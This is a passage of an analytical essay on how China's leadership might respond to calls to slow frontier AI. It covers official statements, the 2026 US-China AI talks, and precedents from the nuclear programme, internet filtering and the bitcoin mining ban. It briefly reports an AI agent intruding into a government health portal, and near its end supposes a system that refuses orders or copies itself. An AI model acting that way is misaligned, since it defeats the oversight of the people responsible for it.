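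Chen put threats to the Party's rule first, writing that adversaries who abuse AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He said "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, automated text and social media bots to invent political rumours and divide society. He then discussed risks to critical infrastructure, data security and the military. For example, foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, and American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger the computer systems that essential services depend on.

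In these accounts, the danger nearly always comes from an enemy using AI, not from a machine its operators can't stop. The CAC's own Governance Framework covers both. Chen's job partly explains the difference, since Chinese security officials customarily list political security first. The order suggests that the security service would judge a powerful domestic model first by whether it helps the Party's enemies, but given this custom, it doesn't prove that the whole leadership ranks the dangers the same way.

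Chen also described AI as the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He wanted AI security strengthened comprehensively, but the published accounts mention no proposal to slow development. Several of the dangers he described are reasons to develop AI faster. He warned that countries with an advantage in AI might use national security as a pretext to restrict technology, monopolise industry standards and keep their systems closed. By this reasoning, being behind is itself a security risk, and a pause would increase it.

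### Replies to Amodei's slowdown proposal

The day before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI was advancing faster than the safeguards for it. He proposed that companies coordinate their pace, and that the United States do so with other democracies. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world and that Washington should continue its chip controls and other measures to slow China down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported slower development. Chen didn't mention any of this, and Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

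State media and the foreign ministry answered within two days. CNA quotes three replies.

- Global Times, on 13 September, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". It claimed the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance, and argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.
- China Daily, on 14 September, called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".
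- Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody.

The accusation that Amodei's plan would preserve American dominance is partly right. He asked for both safety and a continued American lead in the same essay, which gave Chinese readers grounds for connecting the two. His company, Anthropic, was also preparing to go public, and it competes with Chinese laboratories that offer cheaper models. Any rules written by Anthropic, OpenAI and allied governments would probably suit those companies better than Alibaba or DeepSeek.

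Even an equal slowdown might seem unfair to the country that is behind. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by eight months, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and laboratories in both countries agree to work at half their normal pace. The difference in ability would stay the same, but the Chinese laboratories would need about 16 months instead of eight to reach the present American level.

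If only the American laboratories slowed to half speed, the Chinese laboratories would gain half a month's normal progress on them each month and draw level after 16 months. An American slowdown without any measures against China would therefore help Beijing. It could preserve American dominance only if Washington also slowed the Chinese laboratories, for example by tightening chip controls. Amodei recommended doing both, which makes the Chinese objection to his package reasonable, but it isn't a good objection to American companies slowing down by themselves.

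The replies also barely address whether AI is advancing faster than its safeguards, at least in the passages CNA quotes. They focus on Amodei's motives, but his warning could be true even if his company had selfish reasons for giving it. Global Times came closest when it mentioned the risk of losing control, but it used that risk only as a reason to include China.

### The talks that began in Beijing

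The two governments had discussed AI before. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a state television programme from October, traces the talks to a 2023 agreement in San Francisco. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks didn't continue under the next American president. Asia Society says this was mainly because the delegations consisted of diplomats and security generalists without technical expertise or authority over frontier models.

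The programme told viewers that a kind of AI doomsday anxiety hung over American society, and dwelt on American failures, such as an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health portal. But the Party's broadcasters were also willing to show their domestic audience the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's argument for cooperation. Hinton pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together against nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over.

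Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed to start new talks on AI between their governments. China presented this as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society wrote its analysis.

Xi then went to Washington for three days in late September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted new curbs. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in the state television programme that he understood the channel was already operating.

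Trump also made clear that he didn't intend to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed the US led China by a year or more, and said he was "not looking to open it up" to China.

Chinese officials kept presenting the talks as part of global AI governance. On 28 September Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said on 23 October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development,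 governance* (2026). He spoke of developing AI and governing it together, and didn't propose a slower pace.

### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. On the day of the US announcement, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian.

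The two sides then described the meeting differently. The table includes their earlier announcements, with the September wording from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | No matching statement at first | Agreement to hold talks between the governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next exchange in November; a channel for incidents |
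| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions, both announced orally | More cooperation on AI; prevention of security risks; AI under human control |

The phrase "joint guardrails" is Trump's. He told reporters at the White House on 20 November that AI might be "too super", so he and Xi would set up guardrails together. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The day before, Trump had told NBC that he and Xi agreed to set at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). The same day, he told the assembled leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Hürriyet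 Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports.

The Chinese accounts are vaguer. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says that the Chinese statement promised greater cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had been using much the same words since July. This wording is compatible with guardrails but doesn't commit him to any.

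Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding to CNBC on 20 November, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found in late November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. He warned that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and a human might then do no more than press the button the machine suggested.

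Even if strictly enforced, Trump and Xi's understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans would leave laboratories free to train any model they liked. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In his view, American laboratories still had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

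The dispute over chips continued after the summit. On 23 November a reporter asked Guo whether Beijing was trying to buy the older chips that Trump was willing to sell. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Guo only referred to China's existing position. Two days later, responding to reports of new tariffs, he called on Washington to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Florida in December. The AI dialogue was still only expected a few days before Shenzhen, and it isn't clear whether officials have held it since.

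### How Beijing might receive a joint slowdown

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's proposal, but not every possible limit on AI. They objected that other countries would write the rules without them. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. An offer that treated China as an equal would therefore probably get a more polite answer. It would also give Xi a diplomatic success, which Amodei's plan didn't.

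Whether Beijing would accept a slowdown agreement would depend on the terms. An agreement to halve the pace would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to catch up, as the earlier calculation shows. Beijing would find a common ceiling much more attractive. If both countries agreed not to train models beyond the present American level until they had better safeguards, Chinese laboratories could catch up in about eight months. Trump would probably refuse such a ceiling because he doesn't want to give up the American lead.

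Beijing would probably ask for better access to chips as well. It would struggle to explain to Huawei or DeepSeek why China should accept limits on its models while the United States kept restricting their hardware. But that access would also help China build more powerful models if the agreement collapsed, so American negotiators would hesitate to grant it.

Each country would then need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution with both the technical skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The CAC, for example, has no role while a company is training a model. Asia Society expects one to two years of negotiations to produce technical contacts and modest confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological weapons. It thinks the talks would reach self-improving AI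 and loss of control only in the most optimistic case. The negotiations would last about as long as Tang has given Z.AI to work on self-improving AI.

China is much less likely to slow down alone than to accept a joint ceiling. Fear of Mythos has so far led officials to push companies to build something similar, and Chen's article treats a foreign lead as a danger in itself. The Chinese government might still slow down alone after a serious accident with a Chinese model. A joint ceiling would be easier to accept because, for now, it would barely limit Chinese laboratories. If they caught up, it would begin to limit them too, and Xi would have to decide whether to keep it.

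## Precedents: the nuclear weapons programme, the internet and bitcoin mining

China's leaders weighed national power against political control long before they had to do so over AI. Between 1955 and 1970 they built nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite, continuing the work through a famine. From 1994 they spread the internet across the country and filtered it. In 2021 they banned bitcoin mining, although China did more of it than any other country. The reasons for these different choices help in judging what the Party might do about AGI.

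### Why Mao wanted the bomb

Mao Zedong decided in 1954 that China needed its own nuclear weapons. According to Feigenbaum's *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy* (1999), in October that year he told military leaders that imperialists bullied China because they thought it was weak, and asked whether China had the atomic bomb. Feigenbaum also cites a count of seven explicit American nuclear threats against China between 1953 and 1958, five of them before Mao's speech. The leadership therefore had good reason to think the country's survival was at stake.

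The nuclear weapons programme officially began in January 1955. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines from July 1958 in which the leadership decided that any other project for rebuilding the country would "have to take second place". Zhao (2026) reports in *The Bomb is Back* that nuclear weapons took more than half of China's military research and development budget between 1965 and 1979.

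Prestige mattered too. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, is the main English-language history of the programme. It argues that technical achievements such as a high-yield warhead could send a political message to Washington and Moscow, even if China never published a strategy for using its weapons.

The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to give China a prototype bomb and technical data, but withdrew the offer in June 1959. Tong Zhao attributes the reversal to Nikita Khrushchev's alarm at Mao's willingness to contemplate a nuclear war that killed half of humanity if socialism won. Chinese engineers had to finish Soviet-designed plants themselves. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* describes them piecing together documents that had gone through a Soviet shredder. But they had been running a parallel programme in case Soviet help ended, so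 they were able to continue, though more slowly.

### Scientists the Party needed and distrusted

Nuclear weapons don't spread forbidden ideas or put people out of work, so they threatened Party rule much less than AI might. The Party had more difficulty trusting the people who could build them. Of the 23 scientists whom the government later honoured for the bombs, missiles and satellite, 19 had studied abroad, ten of them in the United States. During Mao's political campaigns, a foreign education was enough to make someone a suspected spy.

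Qian Xuesen, who led China's missile programme, had studied at MIT and Caltech and helped found an American rocket laboratory. American officials accused him of being a communist, restricted his movements for five years, then let him leave for China in 1955. Deng Jiaxian, who directed the theoretical design of the atomic bomb, had a doctorate from Purdue University. China trained some leading scientists itself, including Yu Min, who worked out the principle of its hydrogen bomb.

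The leadership gave weapons scientists unusual freedom inside closed institutions. Feigenbaum writes that the managers of the weapons programmes let scientists pursue new ideas even when this conflicted with Maoist hostility to experts. According to Tong Zhao, staff at Base 221, the secret weapons centre in remote Qinghai province, also earned several times as much as physicists elsewhere and could get Maotai, a strictly rationed liquor.

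The scientists also got an exemption from censorship. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Hui Zhang, 2024) describes how researchers looking for clues borrowed every foreign newspaper in the Beijing library, including the *New York Times* and *Pravda* back to 1945. The public couldn't read these papers, and the researchers needed special permission from their ministry. The only clue they found was one sentence that mentioned a "brilliant idea" by the American physicist Edward Teller without explaining it. The exemption resembles the licensed connections that now let Chinese laboratories past the Great Firewall.

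### The debate of 1961

By 1961 the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, had caused a famine in which at least 30 million people died. Senior officials disagreed over whether to suspend the nuclear weapons programme. Tong Zhao writes that opposition was widespread because the programme was expensive and drew on the whole country's industry. Opponents had a strong case, since the money and engineers could have gone to the civilian economy or to conventional weapons.

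Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, tried to answer them by showing that weapons research could also help civilian industry. His staff sent Mao a Japanese report on military production and economic policy, or a summary of it. Mao wrote his comments on it on 16 July 1961.

That same day the Party's leadership ordered other ministries and organisations to hand over people and facilities to the ministry in charge of the bomb. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) contains these demands, among others:

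- 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 factory directors, mine directors and Party secretaries, and 78 other officials, with the officials to be in place before October;
- first claim on the graduates of selected departments at two universities;
- several well-established factories, and priority at others;
- about 50 doctors and medical researchers, a large sanatorium, and the use of a Beijing hospital until the ministry had its own;
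- military transport for all the ministry's supplies.

Technical problems grounded all of China's newly built J-6 fighters from 1959 to 1964. Feigenbaum mentions the political scientist David Bachman's suggestion that these problems made nuclear weapons and missiles more appealing than conventional weapons.

The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, says Mao decided to continue the nuclear weapons programme even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. Lewis and Xue attribute the phrase to Chen Yi, the foreign minister, who is the more likely author. Time's *Red China* reports that Chen told visiting Japanese journalists that China would persist "at the risk of losing our pants". The final decision was Mao's, however, and he chose to pursue the bomb while people were starving.

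### The fifteen-member commission

The argument continued until November 1962, when the leadership set up a Central Special Commission to speed up the work. According to Zhang, its members were Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers.

Feigenbaum's account of the planned economy explains why the programme needed such a powerful body. Planners judged factories by their output, so a factory had no reason to lend its best engineers to research that might take ten years. Only the central leadership could wait that long for results, and a commission with half a dozen ministers on it could overrule anyone who objected. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, less than two years after the commission was founded.

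The leaders also made the important decisions themselves. According to a book extract published by ThePrint, an Indian news site, when bad weather threatened the first test, the commander sent an assistant to Beijing to propose a delay. Zhou agreed, then sent the proposal to Mao and seven other leaders for approval. In a conversation record from the Wilson Center's archive, a Chinese leader says that Mao personally decided to go ahead with the next test despite the criticism it would bring, and left the date to the commission.

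Zhou also pushed for speed. When the minister responsible for the bomb told him that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years, Zhou replied that five was too long. The ministry set 1968 as its target, and the commission approved this the next day. In early 1967 the scientists heard that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year, and brought their own test forward. They exploded a full-size hydrogen bomb on 17 June.

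*China's Techno-Warriors* (Feigenbaum, 2003) traces how the military came to play a large part in China's economic and institutional development. The bomb programme shows why the Party could accept this. Its experts and soldiers had a lot of resources and considerable freedom, but they worked on closed bases, had no public following and depended on the Party for everything.

### What the Cultural Revolution did to the scientists

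In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and the educated classes. That August Zhou drew up a list of people to protect, and Mao approved it. The list saved Qian Xuesen and a few other scientists but left most of their colleagues unprotected.

In 1968 members of a rival political faction beat Yao Tongbin to death. He was a leading specialist in materials for missiles and rockets, with a doctorate from the University of Birmingham. Zhao Jiuzhang, a meteorologist who had led early work on the satellite, killed himself the same year. At Base 221, investigators accused staff of belonging to invented groups of assassins and saboteurs. By September 1971 they had persecuted more than 4,000 people there. More than 310 were permanently disabled, over 40 killed themselves and the authorities executed five. Tong Zhao estimates that about 80%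 of managers and 90% of senior and mid-level scientists and technicians in the nuclear facilities were persecuted.

Even so, the leaders never lost command of the weapons. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* shows that Mao and Zhou authorised the test and Nie supervised it. An American journalist had wrongly written that Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, launched the missile, perhaps without permission.

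It is hard to say how much the persecution slowed the programme. According to Zhang, design work on the first hydrogen device fell behind schedule as the campaign spread in 1966. Yu Min later thought the delay would have been much worse if an official had not approved his design a few months before the upheaval began. China still tested its hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched its first satellite in 1970. But the worst persecution at Base 221 began in 1969, so most of the damage would have affected later weapons.

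Mao wanted the bomb throughout the Cultural Revolution. The campaign had other aims, but it still harmed people in the weapons programme, including Yao Tongbin, whom official favour didn't protect. DeepSeek's researchers could likewise have the leadership's full support and still suffer in a campaign against foreign influence or corruption. The risk seems much smaller today, because Xi's government has never encouraged crowds to attack scientists.

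### Connecting China to the internet

The internet posed a more direct threat to the Party, because it let ordinary people read foreign news and talk to one another. It first came to China as a tool for scientists. In April 1994 a 64-kilobit-per-second line through the American company Sprint gave research institutes in Beijing the country's first full connection. The government was already planning national data networks for customs, banking and the economy, and commercial services soon followed.

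Chinese officials took control of the country's international internet connections before most people had heard of the internet. In February 1996 the State Council required all direct international traffic to use gateways run by the posts and telecommunications ministry. Only four networks could connect to these gateways, each under a government body such as the education commission or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Any company that wanted to sell internet access had to go through one of the four. When China's internet registry first counted users, in October 1997, it found 620,000. There were 22.5 million by the end of 2000 and 253 million by mid-2008, more than in the United States.

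The gateways made filtering practical, since officials had to watch only a few places. In September 1996 they blocked about 100 foreign websites, including those of several American news organisations. The Great Firewall grew out of these early blocks, and over the following years it came to use three main methods:

- It discards traffic to and from listed addresses.
- It gives a false answer when a computer looks up the address of a banned site, so the computer tries to connect to the wrong place.
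- It searches unencrypted traffic for forbidden words, and when it finds one, it sends both computers a forged signal to end the connection.

The public security ministry also began the Golden Shield project in 1998. Writers often use the name for the Firewall, but much of the project was databases and communications for the police.

### The dictator's dilemma

Many Western politicians thought this control couldn't last. In 1985 George Shultz, the American secretary of state, argued that communist governments could either suppress information technology and fall behind economically, or allow it and lose control of what people knew. Later writers called this the dictator's dilemma. George W. Bush expected the internet to undermine the Party. *China's Long March to Technological Supremacy* (Gewirtz, 2019) quotes him in a 1999 debate: "Imagine if the Internet took hold in China. Imagine how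 freedom would spread."

The argument works only if the economic benefits can't be separated from the political danger. If a country can have online shopping only by letting everyone read about Tiananmen Square, its government has to choose. Filtering eased the dilemma because most of the economic benefit came from activities with no political content, such as email between companies, payments and video games. The Firewall could leave these alone and block the rest.

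Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas examined eight authoritarian countries in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003) and rejected the idea that the internet necessarily weakens such governments. China encouraged wide use of the internet but controlled it through filters, regulation, self-censorship by companies and its own online services. Cuba limited access mainly to approved institutions, which avoided some of the political risk but gave up much of the economic benefit. The comparison shows that China chose its approach, and that a more fearful government could have kept the internet small.

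Margaret Roberts explains in *Censored* (2018) why filters can work even though people can get around them. She distinguishes three methods of censorship: fear of punishment, "friction", which makes information slower or harder to reach, and "flooding", which buries it under other material. If reading a blocked article takes ten minutes and a small fee, an exporter whose business depends on it will still read it. A student who is only mildly curious will read something else, and may never notice that she has been discouraged. The government can therefore keep most people away from a subject without imprisoning many of them or cutting off those whose work needs foreign information.

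But friction can fail when it disrupts something people already enjoy. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users installed software to get around the Firewall, which also gave them access to Twitter and Facebook. Censors do better if they act before people form a habit. That helps to explain why the 1996 gateways were so useful, and it would also be a reason to test chatbots before the public can use them, as the CAC does.

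When filtering wasn't enough, the Party was willing to cut off internet access. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities left the region's businesses and more than 20 million people without most of the internet for about ten months. The Party had no need to do this to the whole country, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have been willing to.

In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) sees the same pattern well beyond the internet. Personal freedom expanded enormously as the private economy grew, but the authorities kept strict control of the media, universities and online content, and never allowed independent political organisation. The internet could grow because officials found a way to fit it into this arrangement.

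### The bitcoin mining ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government issues. In bitcoin mining, computers around the world compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next group of transactions to a public record and receives new coins. Mining takes specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so miners go where power is cheap.

Bitcoin miners favoured China for years because it had cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, surplus hydropower in Sichuan in the rainy season, and the leading makers of mining machines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the computing power used for mining worldwide by locating the computers connected to large groups of miners.

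| Date | Estimated Chinese share of bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July 2021 | 0% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability, under Vice-Premier Liu He, called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Provinces began closing mines within weeks. The world's total mining power fell by about half between May and July, then recovered by the end of the year as miners moved their machines to countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States, which became the largest mining country. In September the planning commission and ten other bodies announced a nationwide ban on new mining projects and ordered existing ones to close.

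The figure of zero for July 2021 was misleading. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many Chinese miners had hidden their location and kept mining, then become less careful once the danger seemed to have passed. But most of the industry had gone, and the miners who remained could not operate openly.

### Why officials gave up mining

Officials gave two main reasons for the ban. The financial committee wanted to stop individual investors' losses from spreading through society. The planning commission said that mining used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy or to technological progress. Xi had promised in September 2020 that China's emissions would peak before 2030, and Inner Mongolia had already moved to close its bitcoin mines after missing its energy targets.

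Energy can't be the whole explanation, because Sichuan closed mines that ran on hydropower just as the rainy season was producing more electricity than the province could easily use. Outside observers also point to control of money. China limits how much foreign currency each person may buy, normally to $50,000 a year. Someone who mines bitcoin in China can pay for the electricity in yuan and sell the coins abroad for dollars without a bank's approval. Officials were also testing a digital yuan, issued by the central bank, which lets the state see far more of people's transactions than bitcoin does.

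The Party supported blockchain, the kind of shared record on which bitcoin depends. In October 2019 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on it and called for China to take a leading position. A month later the planning commission dropped bitcoin mining from a list of industries to eliminate, though an April draft had included it. Less than two years after that, officials banned mining but continued to promote blockchains that companies and the state could supervise. Xi's support for blockchain therefore didn't protect everything connected with it, which is a reason not to read too much into his study session on AI in April 2025.

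China put control ahead of its lead in bitcoin mining, but officials had little reason to value that lead. Anyone with more than half of the world's mining power can block transactions or spend the same coins twice, so Chinese miners could in theory have disrupted bitcoin by acting together. But they were competing private businesses, and disrupting bitcoin would have destroyed the value of their own coins. China gave up a profitable business but little technical knowledge, because it kept the companies that design mining machines, which continued selling them abroad.

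The timing may also have mattered. The ban came during the platform crackdown, and officials might have tolerated the mines for longer if growth had already weakened.

### Three conditions that seem to matter

The most important difference between the cases is whether the leadership saw a military need. Leaders thought China could not be safe without the bomb, so they continued the weapons programme through a famine. They wanted the internet mainly for economic reasons and were willing to disconnect a whole region to preserve stability. Bitcoin mining had no obvious military use.

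It also matters whether a small group can do the work. The Party could isolate the bomb's designers and keep the privileges it gave them from spreading through society. It couldn't do that with the internet, which is useful because so many people have it, or with bitcoin mining, which anyone with a suitable machine can do at home.

If a technology has to spread, much depends on whether officials can build controls into it. They could filter internet traffic at the gateways and give every internet company legal duties. But Bitcoin has no owner whom they could order to reverse a payment or remove a user. They could license exchanges and mines, but the currency would still work without their permission.

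| | Nuclear weapons | Internet | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did leaders see a military need? | Yes, urgent | Not mainly | No | Yes, but they haven't said AGI is essential |
| Could a small group do the work? | Yes | No | No | Training, yes; wide use, no |
| Could officials build in controls? | Yes, by controlling the sites and staff | Yes, at gateways and companies | Not in the currency itself | Yes for content; uncertain for loss of control |
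| What did the Party do? | Continued at enormous cost | Spread it and filtered it | Banned it | Promotes it, with rules on public use |

### Where frontier AI fits

Of the three precedents, the nuclear weapons programme most resembles training a frontier model. A few laboratories with expensive equipment do most of the work, foreign suppliers have cut them off from important technology, and the leadership considers the United States a dangerous rival. Leading researchers also reportedly face travel limits, somewhat as weapons scientists do. If Xi decided that China's safety depended on AGI, the nuclear precedent suggests that he would accept almost any economic cost to get it.

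Unlike Mao's nuclear scientists, most AI laboratories need paying customers or outside investors. A closed state programme might have all the chips it needed, but it would lose the income and user feedback that help to improve commercial models.

If Beijing began a crash programme, it might issue an order like that of July 1961, and officials might take engineers from several companies and give them factories, power and computing equipment. No such order for AI has come to light. That is limited evidence against a secret programme, because a Party history journal published the 1961 order only in 1994. Hiding a crash programme would be harder now, because a frontier laboratory needs large data centres and its employees have colleagues at other companies who would notice if they disappeared.

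AI products look more like the internet. Officials want them throughout the economy, and political tuning works much like internet filtering, since it suppresses some answers and leaves the rest usable. The history of the internet suggests that the Party will keep both censorship and rapid development as long as useful abilities and forbidden subjects remain this easy to separate.

The Firewall and the bomb are both poor guides to the risk of losing control of an AI system. The Firewall protects the Party from what people might read, and anyone who gets past it still has only human abilities. A filter on political answers would not stop an AI system from pursuing its own aims. Such a system might also refuse orders or copy itself, which a nuclear weapon could not do. If officials concluded that engineers could not build reliable controls into a very capable model, it would share the feature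 of bitcoin they found hardest to accept, which was that they could not control it.

Published model weights are already partly beyond official control, since nobody can recall them or stop users abroad from removing the political tuning. Officials have tolerated this because the models bring influence and customers, whereas bitcoin mainly used up electricity and gave people a way around currency controls. Officials could change their minds about a model that helped people in China to organise protests or attack government systems.

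The mining ban also shows how quickly officials can close an industry. They shut down most of the world's largest mining sector in about two months, largely because provinces could identify mines by their electricity use and cut off the power. A data centre for training frontier models would be at least as easy to find. Surviving miners could spread small groups of machines across many sites, but a large training run normally needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, so China could enforce a ban on large training runs more easily than its ban on mining. However, a ban on AGI would give up something with obvious military value, which the mining ban did not.

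These comparisons don't show how often the Party chooses power over control. The three cases stand out because they ended differently, so it would be meaningless to say that the Party chooses power two times out of three. A proper count would have to include many less dramatic decisions, such as those on satellite television, genetic engineering and encrypted messaging, as well as technologies the Party never found threatening and inventions that nobody pursued because they expected officials to object.

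Three cases are also too few to show which condition caused the outcomes. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and these cases cover at most three. None combines an urgent military need with a technology that officials can't control, as AGI might. The cases also come from different periods, and only the mining ban began under Xi. Mao continued the bomb programme when many of his officials wanted to suspend it, so a leader's personal judgement may matter more than any of these conditions.
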